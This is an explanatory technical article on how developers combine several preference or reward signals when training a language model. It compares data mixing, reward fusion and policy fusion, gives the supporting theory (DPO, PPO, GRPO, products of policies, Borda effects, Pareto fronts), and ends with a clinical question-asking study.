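# Combining several preference or reward signals in one language model: data mixing, reward fusion and policy fusion

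## Three places to combine preference signals

Developers usually want a language model's answers to have several qualities, such as correctness, clear wording, reasonable length and no dangerous advice. Each quality tends to have its own training signal, either a set of judgements about which of two answers is better or a program that scores answers. Training can move a model in only one direction at a time, so the developer has to combine the signals at some point.

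Preference signals can be combined in the training data, in the reward, or by combining trained models. Here, an attribute, or objective, is one quality with its own preference data or reward. Data mixing pools the training data for all the attributes and trains one model on the pool. Reward fusion combines the signals in the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. Policy fusion trains a separate model for each attribute and combines the trained models. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) compared the three under these names on clinical questions. Other researchers use other names, and sometimes one name covers two quite different procedures.

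### From preference pairs to a policy

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, and it generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability toward high-scoring answers.

The scores often come from human choices. In the usual procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, review, developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. The model then produces two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. The result is a preference pair: a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. A reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number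 $r(x,y)$, learns to reproduce these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This loss depends only on the differences between scores, and training produces larger differences when annotators choose more consistently. A one-point lead in clarity therefore may not mean the same as a one-point lead in brevity, which is a problem when the two scores are added.

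A policy that chases the reward alone can drift toward strange answers on which the reward model is unreliable. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

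The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Nobody can compute that best policy directly, because the rescaling involves every possible answer. Three training methods for approximating it recur throughout the literature on combining signals.

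Schulman and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy samples answers, and PPO estimates for each token an advantage $\hat A_t$: how much better things turned out than expected. In the form that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives, with $\rho_t$ for the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises

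$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, which discourages very large changes in a single update. For language models, developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token. PPO also needs a value model to estimate the expected reward used to compute the advantage. This is typically another network about as large as the policy.

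Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ receives this advantage. The clipped objective is the same as in PPO, except that the KL penalty is in the loss instead of the reward. Four answers with rewards 3, 2, 2 and 1 get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt.

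Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without both the reward model and the sampling. They turn the formula for the best policy around, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

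Here $h_w$ measures how much more probable the policy makes the preferred answer than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale, and $h_l$ measures the same for the rejected answer. Training widens the gap between $h_w$ and $h_l$.

The training method limits how a developer can combine preference signals. Ordinary DPO doesn't produce a standalone reward model, so a developer who uses it can mix data or fuse policies but has no reward model scores to combine.

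### One example through the three methods

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) train models to solve mathematics problems correctly, clearly and briefly, with a simple rule as the reward for each objective. The accuracy reward is 1 if the final boxed answer matches the reference. The clarity reward is 1 if the response has a boxed answer and visible step-by-step structure. The conciseness reward is 1 if the response is shorter than the running average. Suppose a developer training such a model also has a set of preference pairs for each objective, with right solutions ranked above wrong ones, orderly solutions above muddled ones, and short solutions above long ones.

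With data mixing, the developer pools the three sets and runs DPO once, or fits one reward model to the pool and runs PPO. The pooled pairs aren't labelled with the attribute that each was judged on. Suppose the clarity annotators prefer a fully worked solution to a bare one nine times in ten, and the brevity annotators prefer the bare one nine times in ten. If the pool holds equal numbers of both judgements, each solution wins half the time, and the fitted reward model gives them equal scores. With three clarity judgements for every brevity judgement, the worked solution wins 70% of the time. Each attribute's share of the data therefore acts as its weight, whether or not anyone chose the shares for that purpose.

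Reward fusion keeps the attributes separate for one step longer than data mixing does. In score fusion, each attribute has its own reward model or rule, and the policy trains on a weighted sum $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$. The sum is explicit but discards information. For example, under Lu and Jiang's rules with equal weights, a correct, short answer without visible steps and a wrong, short answer with tidy steps both score 2, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO, a variant of GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding, which stops a reward with a wide range from dominating the sum, but the policy still receives one number per answer.

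Reward-model merging also produces a single score, but from one network made by averaging the reward models' weights, parameter by parameter. Li and colleagues use "reward fusion" only for this procedure. They did not sum scores because PPO would then have to hold every reward model in memory. The merged network's score generally differs from the average of the separate scores because a neural network is not linear in its weights. Merging also requires reward models with the same architecture and, in practice, a common starting point, whereas score fusion can add a neural network's output to the result of a short program.

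Policy fusion postpones the combination until there are three specialist policies, one accurate, one clear and one brief. The simplest way to join them is weight merging. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy per reward from a shared starting model and interpolate:

$$\theta = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2 + \lambda_3\theta_3, \qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3 = 1$$

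They choose the $\lambda$ values afterwards, by testing mixtures on validation prompts. Trying every combination of weights for three attributes in steps of one tenth would take 66 training runs with score fusion but only three with weight merging. Weight merging relies on the merged model doing at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' results. Rame and colleagues find that this holds for models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, and note that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

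A related method adds weighted task vectors to the starting model, where each task vector $\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$ is the difference between a specialist and that model. This is equivalent to interpolation when the coefficients sum to one, but they often do not. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, add five task vectors with a coefficient of 0.6 each. The coefficients therefore sum to three, which puts the merged model outside the region between the specialists.

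Another option is to keep the specialists separate and combine their predictions at every token. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) takes a weighted sum of their logits, the raw token scores that a model converts into probabilities. It also subtracts the logits of a "negative" policy trained on answers that fail any of the rewards. A user can change the weights for each request without retraining. Computation grows with the number of policies, but the paper avoids storing several full models by using one shared network with a learned prefix for each policy. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a very low probability from one specialist can nearly rule out a token. If two equally weighted specialists give a token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, averaging their logits gives it 0.03 before rescaling, while averaging their probabilities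 gives it 0.45.

Distillation trains another model, the student, to imitate the specialists, called teachers. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and the loss compares its probabilities with a teacher's at each token. The student therefore learns from situations that its own writing leads it into. *Nash-MOPD* (2026) gives the usual loss as the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{T_k})$ between the student and teacher $k$, averaged over all tokens in a batch. Prompts that draw long answers therefore get more weight than their share of the prompts, the same sort of hidden weighting that data mixing has. The variants can also be combined. In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) start one of their students from the merged weights of its teachers.

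| Method | What the developer trains | What has to be kept to use the model | When the weights between attributes become fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixing | One policy, sometimes with one reward model | The policy | Before training, through the shares of the data |
| Score fusion | A reward model per attribute (or a rule), then one policy | The policy | Before policy training |
| Reward-model merging | A reward model per attribute, then one policy | The policy | At the merge, before policy training |
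| Weight merging | One policy per attribute | The merged policy, plus the specialists if the weights may change | After all training |
| Joined predictions | One policy per attribute, or one network with a prefix for each | Every policy | At each use |
| Distillation | One policy per attribute, then a student | The student | Before the student's training |

The timing matters more in practice than in theory, since under idealised conditions reward fusion and policy fusion can arrive at the same policy.

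### Separate domains, or several rewards on one answer

Studies of "multi-objective" training describe two different situations in mostly the same terms. In the first, every prompt belongs to a single domain. Wu and colleagues, for example, use prompts from mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and software tool use, each with a checker for its own domain. Data mixing then means drawing prompts from domain $i$ with probability $p_i$. Each answer receives only one score, so score fusion does not apply. In the second situation, the same answer receives several rewards, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity for a solution to a mathematics problem.

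Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, explicitly distinguish separate domains from several rewards on one answer, because distillation works differently in the two cases. With separate domains, the developer can send each prompt to the teacher that specialises in it. This routing is impossible when several rewards apply to one answer, because the accuracy specialist and the brevity specialist are both relevant to every token. In that case, they average the teachers' probabilities and train the student to assign probability to everything the average makes likely, while a balanced sum of the rewards still applies to the whole answer.

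Averaging teachers seems to work better when they represent different rewards for the same answer than when they cover separate domains. Fang and colleagues studied separate domains and warn that averaging dilutes a confident specialist when the other teachers give the right token little probability. On a scale where the untrained student scores 0 and the best teacher on each benchmark scores 1, their student reached 0.79 with averaged teachers and 0.90 with routing. Wang and colleagues applied several rewards to each answer and found that a uniform average was the strongest of the mixtures they tried. Both experiments used small models. The results are compatible because a mathematics teacher's predictions on a logic puzzle are mostly noise, while a brevity teacher's predictions on a mathematics solution reflect part of what the developer asked for.

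Conflicts between tasks also differ in kind from conflicts between rewards on a single answer. A policy receives the prompt before it answers, so one model could in principle behave like the mathematics specialist on mathematics and like the coding specialist on code. If training on one hurts the other, the cause is the shared weights or the training process, and a larger model or a better method might remove it. Rewards on a single answer can directly contradict each other. In one of Lu and Jiang's tests, the helpfulness reward rises with length up to 150 words, while the conciseness reward favours responses shorter than average. Up to that length, no method of combination can fully satisfy both. Success in merging a mathematics model with a coding model is therefore weak evidence that merging will reconcile clarity with brevity.

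Preference signals can come from separate data sets and still apply to the same domain. In the running example, each preference pair concerns one attribute, but the finished model has to show all three attributes in every answer.

### Pareto front, interference and separability

When objectives conflict, there may be no single best model. Suppose model A solves 80% of problems in 200 tokens on average, model B solves 75% in 120 tokens, and model C solves 74% in 150. If only accuracy and length matter, C is a bad choice because B is both more accurate and shorter. A is more accurate than B but uses more tokens. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes like A and B, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Rame and colleagues point out that the true front is unknown in real applications and depends on the training procedure, since better data or a better algorithm could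 move it. Researchers can only compare the fronts that different methods reach with everything else held equal.

Interference is a loss on one objective caused by training or combining it with others. Lu and Jiang test for this using training curves. They count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than the noise in its curve and by more than 15% of its observed range, while at least one other objective improves after that peak. This test alone cannot establish that the other objectives caused the drop, because reinforcement learning on a single reward is also unstable. They therefore set the threshold above the largest drop in models trained on accuracy alone, which was 11% of their accuracy range. Jointly trained models in the same comparison lost 23–45%.

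Separability is the degree to which one attribute can be measured or changed independently of the others. Scoring rules can link two attributes even before training. Under Lu and Jiang's rules, for example, a response with no boxed answer scores zero for both accuracy and clarity. Li and colleagues try to avoid this problem in their data by rewriting each question along one attribute at a time while holding the rest constant.

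Changing one attribute without affecting the others is harder. Li and colleagues describe policy fusion as the strategy that "maximally preserves attribute strengths and interpretability". This is plausible for the specialists, which can still be inspected separately, but less obvious for the merged model, where a single set of weights produces every attribute. Even with joined predictions, where clarity has its own weight that can be adjusted at each use, raising that weight may lengthen the answers or reduce accuracy. A separate control shows that an attribute is separable only if adjusting it leaves the other attributes unchanged.

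## What the theory predicts

Suppose that training always finds the best policy for the developer's objective. Score fusion and policy fusion can then produce exactly the same model, provided that the developer trains every specialist from the same reference model with the same KL penalty and multiplies the specialists' probabilities. Data mixing generally produces a different model, which sometimes prefers the opposite answer.

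### Why multiplying policies adds their rewards

The best policy for a single reward $r_k$, described earlier in words, is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_k(x)}$$

where $Z_k(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r_k$ and put the result into the training objective. The reference terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_k(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

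The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi_k$.

Now take one specialist per reward, raise each one's probabilities to the power $w_k$, and multiply. If the weights sum to one, the copies of the reference policy combine into a single copy:

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

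The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) base multi-objective decoding on this identity in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. The method needs no reward models, so it also works for DPO policies.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) applies the same algebra to a trained policy and its reference. Multiplying $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}$ by $\pi_k^{\lambda}$ gives the policy that training would have found with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. A developer can therefore weaken or strengthen the KL penalty after training.

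If the conditions don't hold, the product optimises a different objective. If specialist $k$ trained with its own penalty $\beta_k$, its reward enters the sum with weight $w_k/\beta_k$, so halving the penalty doubles that weight. If the specialists started from different reference models, the product's reference is a blend of those models. Multiplying three specialists with a weight of one each counts the reference three times, so the developer has to divide by it twice. Liang and colleagues avoid this by setting the weights so that the total for the positive policies, minus the weight of the negative one, equals one.

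The formula also shows how separable the attributes are under perfect training. Suppose the developer keeps the reference fixed and raises the weight on attribute $k$ alone. The expected reward for another attribute $j$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_j]}{\partial w_k} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(r_j, r_k)$$

where the covariance is over the answers that the current policy gives to the prompt. If clearer answers tend to be longer, more weight on clarity means a lower brevity reward, however good the training method. Two attributes separate only where their rewards are uncorrelated. Lu and Jiang use a related covariance law to explain interference during training.

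### Where the identity fails

The identity depends on the KL penalty, which turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities. Shi and colleagues derive the right combination for other penalties. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence, for example, makes their decoding rule a weighted harmonic mean. For the earlier token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, this gives 0.002, compared with 0.03 under the ordinary penalty.

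With no penalty, the specialists don't contain enough information to identify the best compromise. Suppose the accuracy reward gives answer 1 a score of 1 and answer 2 a score of −1, and the brevity reward does the reverse. Both rewards give answer 3 a score of ½ and answer 4 a score of 0. The accuracy specialist always picks answer 1 and the brevity specialist always picks answer 2, although answer 3 has the highest average. If answers 3 and 4 swap scores, answer 4 becomes the best compromise, but the specialists don't change. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that no rule based on the specialists alone can be right in both cases.

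The KL penalty solves this problem because it keeps the probability of every answer the reference model could produce above zero. The small probabilities reflect how much reward each specialist's reward function assigned to the answers the specialist did not choose. If the penalty is very weak, those probabilities become tiny, and a real network probably doesn't learn them accurately.

A more practical difficulty is that the identity concerns whole answers, while language models generate one token at a time. Let $y_{<t}$ be the text so far and $y_{\le t}$ the same text with the next token added. The correct probability of that token under the product is

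$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_k} \cdot V(y_{\le t}), \qquad V(y_{\le t}) = \sum_{z} \prod_k \pi_k(z \mid x, y_{\le t})^{w_k}$$

where $z$ runs over all possible ways to finish the answer. The factor $V$ equals one if the specialists agree about the rest of the answer and is smaller if they disagree. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, so methods that add logits leave it out.

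Suppose an accuracy specialist and a brevity specialist each assign equal probability to two opening words. After the first word, the accuracy specialist writes out full working 99% of the time, while the brevity specialist gives a bare answer 99% of the time. After the second, their predictions are identical. Adding their logits with equal weights gives each opening word a 50% chance. The correct product gives the first word only 17%, because each way of continuing from it is very unlikely under one of the specialists.

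Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show the effect with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. Multiplying the two prompts' probabilities token by token gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy", which start with words that suit either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-answer product and 0.090 with the token-by-token product. To correct the error, they keep many partial answers at once, weight them by how well they fit the whole-answer product, and resample. The result gets closer to the correct distribution as the number of partial answers grows,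 but the method takes more computation.

Robotics researchers met this problem earlier. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) combined separately learned skills so that a robot arm could stack Lego blocks while avoiding a tower. They proved an upper bound on the loss from combining skills this way, which depends on how far the original policies diverge.

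*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case where the loss is large. One target gives 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, another gives the reverse, and a third gives 0.75 on both. The third target is best under equal weights, but neither specialist goes there. Both specialists first move towards the corner that holds their own targets and diverge only later, so the step-by-step product also moves towards that corner. Hunt and colleagues learn a correction that plays the same role as $V$, and the corrected policy reaches the third target. The correction becomes much harder to estimate with more than two rewards.

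The difficulty disappears if we treat the three targets as three complete answers. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, each specialist assigns the compromise a probability of about 8%, but the product of the two assigns it 86%. In this example, the specialists contain the information needed to find the compromise, but combining them one step at a time loses it.

Real specialists are also imperfect, but Shi and colleagues prove that the combined policy falls short of the best possible value by at most $2e^{C}L$. Here $L$ is the largest error in any specialist's log-probability for any answer, and $C$ limits how far the specialists, real and ideal, are from the reference model. This guarantee is weak for long answers, because an error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to $L = 5$ over 500 tokens. The proof also assumes that training can set each answer's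 probability independently, which isn't true of a neural network.

### How well multi-objective decoding works

Despite these approximations, multi-objective decoding performed well in Shi and colleagues' experiments. At each step, it adds the specialists' weighted logits and picks a high-scoring token. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and combined them with equal weights. The total reward was 12.8% higher than when they averaged the models' parameters.

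In summarisation, combining the specialists generally gave better trade-offs than retraining with PPO on the weighted sum of rewards, but PPO did better at balancing harmlessness with humor. Both methods have the same ideal policy, so the summarisation result suggests that the PPO run stopped short of the optimum. Reward models scored the answers, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher reward alone doesn't prove that the answers are better.

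They also combined a coding model with 7 billion parameters and two general models with 13 billion, a combination that does not meet the conditions of the identity. It scored 45.1 on a coding test when the coding model had a weight of 0.75, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone. The method can therefore work when the theory's conditions do not hold, but the weights then need to be tested.

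### Pooled preference labels act like votes

Data mixing averages preference probabilities instead of rewards. Suppose accuracy, clarity and brevity annotators all compare answers A and B. In the Bradley–Terry model, let A's reward be 6 points higher than B's for accuracy and 1.5 points lower for each of clarity and brevity.

With equal weights, the average lead is $(6 - 1.5 - 1.5)/3 = 1$ point in favour of A, which corresponds to a preference probability of 73%. If the developer instead pools equal numbers of labels from the three groups, the share that favours A is

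$$\frac{\sigma(6) + \sigma(-1.5) + \sigma(-1.5)}{3} = \frac{0.998 + 0.182 + 0.182}{3} \approx 0.45$$

A reward model fitted to the pool therefore puts A behind by about 0.18 points, and the winner changes. The large lead on accuracy has little effect because a probability cannot exceed one, so a lead of 60 points would affect the pool almost exactly as much as a lead of 6.

The specialists' policies show the same contrast. With $\beta = 1$ and equal reference probabilities, the three specialists choose A with probabilities of 0.998, 0.182 and 0.182. Multiplying the policies gives A a 73% chance, and averaging their probabilities gives it 45%. The match between pooled labels and averaged probabilities is special to $\beta = 1$, however. A weaker penalty exaggerates whatever preference each policy has learned:

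| Method, with equal weights | Chance of A with $\beta = 1$ | Chance of A with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One policy trained on the average reward | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Product of the three specialists | 73% | over 99.9% |
| One policy trained on the pooled labels | 45% | 14% |
| Average of the specialists' probabilities | 45% | 33% |

Pooling can be reasonable here. A lead of 6 points means that annotators almost always agree about which answer is more accurate, but people can agree about a trivial difference. Averaging the rewards treats that agreement as importance, which gives the better result if answer B contains a dangerous error. Pooling prevents an attribute from overwhelming the others just because it is easier to judge.

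With more than two answers, pooling can also go against the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affected a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the attribute an annotator was judging. They prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes that the data cover all pairs equally and that the reward model can assign any score to any answer.

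Suppose clarity annotators provide 60% of the labels and rank three answers A, B, C, while brevity annotators provide the other 40% and rank the answers B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of their comparisons. But averaged over both opponents, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. The pooled reward model therefore scores B above A. Without C in the data, it would score A higher, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer sampled.

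Siththaranjan and colleagues find that pooled preferences rank answers in the same order as average utility if the hidden differences act like similar, independent noise on every answer. A real conflict between attributes violates this condition because it affects some answers much more than others. They also prove that no method can always recover the average utility from unlabelled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Recording the attribute behind each comparison avoids this problem because the developer can fit a separate reward model for each attribute.

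One synthetic test used a hidden coin flip to decide whether certain options were worth a lot or nothing. The fitted scores followed the Borda count rather than the average utility. A second experiment used reward models trained on a public data set in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the pooled model 25%. A weighted sum could also have produced a rate between the other two, so only the synthetic test supports the Borda count specifically.

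They also tried a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. Judging answers by the bottom of the range penalises those the two objectives disagree on. This cut the rate of harmful choices from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

The voting problem largely disappears when the labels come from separate domains, because a sufficiently flexible reward model can use the prompt to identify which preferences apply.

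### What a student learns from several teachers

Distillation can train the student to match either the product or the average of the teachers, depending on the loss. Chan and colleagues show that the weighted product is the distribution $\pi$ that minimises $\sum_k w_k D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$. The weighted average minimises the same sum with the two distributions swapped, $\sum_k w_k D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)$. The product concentrates on answers that are reasonably likely under all the teachers, while the average keeps some probability on any answer that is likely under at least one.

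Multi-teacher on-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$. If several teachers score the same answer, an ideal student moves towards the product of their distributions, which is also the policy that score fusion would give. In practice, each training step often holds the preceding text fixed and compares only the next token. The student then learns the token-by-token product, which omits the factor $V$. Wang and colleagues average the teachers' probabilities instead of multiplying them, so their distillation term has a different target.

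Chan and colleagues find that products consistently beat averages of probabilities across a range of text generation tasks. *BUMP* (2026) summarises earlier work with more mixed results, in which averaging probabilities suits confident, well-calibrated models, while averaging logits often gives sharper, more accurate predictions. Neither comparison involves policies trained on conflicting rewards. For such policies, the theory favours the product only if the weighted sum of rewards is what the developer wants.

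### When averaging weights resembles joining predictions

Weight merging has no exact identity behind it. The argument for it is that if two specialists are close together, a network's outputs change almost linearly along the line between them. Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, set up the comparison by looking at the logits $f$ of a merged model and the average logits of the originals. With $\delta = \theta_2 - \theta_1$ and a merging coefficient $\alpha$, a second-order approximation gives

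$$f(x;\theta_1 + \alpha\delta) \approx (1-\alpha) f(x;\theta_1) + \alpha f(x;\theta_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ measures how sharply a logit curves as the weights change. The last term is the error. It is small if the specialists are close or the curvature between them is low, and halving the distance between them reduces it to a quarter.

Rame and colleagues argue that a shared pre-trained starting point keeps fine-tuned models close enough for merging their weights to work. They prove that merging gives nearly Pareto-optimal results in a simplified case, where each reward is a quadratic function of the weights and the rewards curve along the same directions. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) reports that models that share part of their training usually lose little accuracy when averaged, but calls it unclear why averaging weights substitutes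 so well for combining predictions.

Shi and colleagues show that averaging weights is identical to averaging logits if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer. They also give a case where the match fails completely. An attention layer compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of a "query" matrix and a "key" matrix. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the product unchanged, so the two versions of the model behave identically. But their average has zeros in both matrices, and the layer can no longer weight tokens by relevance. Fine-tuning from a shared model is unlikely to reverse signs like this, but the example shows that similar behaviour alone doesn't make merging safe.

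They also prove that, for some networks and rewards, no interpolation of the specialists' weights gives the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Even where a good interpolation exists, its coefficients may differ from the weights on the rewards, which is a reason to choose the coefficients by testing, as Rame and colleagues do.

Weight merging therefore approximates twice, using averaged weights in place of averaged logits and averaged logits in place of the product over whole answers. The first approximation measurably reduces performance. Besides Shi and colleagues' 12.8% gap, Liu and colleagues found worse performance when they blended the weights of a trained model and its reference instead of their logits.

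Task-vector coefficients can sum to more than one. In Wu and colleagues' merge of five specialists, they sum to three. By the same reasoning, if logits were linear in the weights, this merge would be equivalent to training on the average of the five implied rewards with a KL penalty one third as strong. Strengthening the training modestly in this way can help if the original training was cautious, but larger increases can do harm. When Liu and colleagues strengthened a chat model's training tenfold by combining logits, its answers began to lose coherence.

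Reward-model merging relies on the same approximation, with the reward score in place of the logit. If the approximation holds, the merged model's score is close to an average of the separate models' scores. Policy training can magnify any error, because the best policy depends on $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of half a point in the difference between two answers' scores changes their relative probability by a factor of about 150.

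### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Both score fusion and the product of policies aim for the best weighted sum of rewards. When the developer chooses from a fixed set of policies, there can be policies on the Pareto front that no choice of weights selects. Suppose policy A scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on brevity, policy B scores the reverse, and policy C scores 0.4 on both. Neither A nor B is better than C on both objectives, so C is on the front. With a weight of $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on brevity, the weighted sum is $w$ for A, $1-w$ for B and 0.4 for C. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so C never has the highest sum.

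If C scored 0.75 on both, as in Hunt and colleagues' example, it would win for any $w$ between 0.25 and 0.75. In general, a weighted sum can select only policies on the outer edge of the shape formed by joining all the outcomes with straight lines, so it misses any policy that falls in a dent between them.

Randomising removes the dents in the Pareto front. A developer who flips a coin for each request to choose between A and B gets an average of 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than C. With other odds, the average can fall anywhere on the line between A and B. Once such mixtures are available, every point on the Pareto front is a best choice for some set of weights. A language model assigns probabilities to its answers, so if training could produce any distribution over answers, the front would have no dents.

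Real networks can't represent every distribution, so a mixture of two good networks may not correspond to any single network of the same size. Averages can also hide a poor result. In the coin-flip example, half of the answers are correct but long, and the other half are short but wrong. A developer who needs both qualities in the same answer might reasonably prefer C, and could train for this by rewarding only answers that are both correct and short.

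A weighted sum is also limited where the front is straight. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them have the same total, so the weights don't determine which one training finds. The KL penalty breaks the tie, but only by favouring the mixture closest to the reference model.

Constraints give the developer more direct control. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) maximises one main objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. If the developer wants the most accurate policy with a brevity score of at least 0.3, the best choice from the fixed set is C, which no weighted sum could select. If mixtures are allowed, the best choice is to use A 70% of the time and B 30%. Equal weights would not single out this mixture, because they score every mixture of A and B the same.

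## A three-way test on clinical questions

Under ideal training, reward fusion and policy fusion can produce the same model. Li and colleagues tested how much the methods differ in practice. Their framework, ALFA (alignment via fine-grained attributes), trains a language model to ask patients useful follow-up questions. Models trained this way made 56.6% fewer diagnostic errors than existing instruction-tuned models. The method of combining attributes had a much smaller effect on diagnosis, and perhaps none. Under PPO, however, it had a very large effect on how often judges preferred the model's questions.

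### Six attributes, varied one at a time

ALFA divides question quality into six attributes. Clarity, focus and answerability apply to any question, while medical accuracy, diagnostic relevance and avoiding diagnostic bias are specific to medicine. A question shows diagnostic bias if it steers the patient towards one suspected illness, such as glandular fever, before the evidence supports that diagnosis.

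The questions come from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and get replies from other users, some with verified medical credentials. Li and colleagues extracted 24,263 questions from 17,425 threads. They used 4,463 for training, 433 for validation and 620 for testing, with no post in more than one set.

A Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters then rewrote each training question twice for each attribute, once to improve that attribute and once to worsen it, with instructions to keep everything else constant. To make a question less clear, for example, it might replace "in the past week" with "lately". The improved, original and worsened versions form three preference pairs, so 4,463 questions and six attributes give about 80,000 pairs.

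Li and colleagues checked the rewriting by having GPT-4o rank the three versions on the target attribute. They discarded the 13.9% of pairs that GPT-4o ranked against the intended order, which left 69,141 for training. Clarity was the hardest attribute to control, with about 77% of its pairs passing, compared with 94% for avoiding diagnostic bias.

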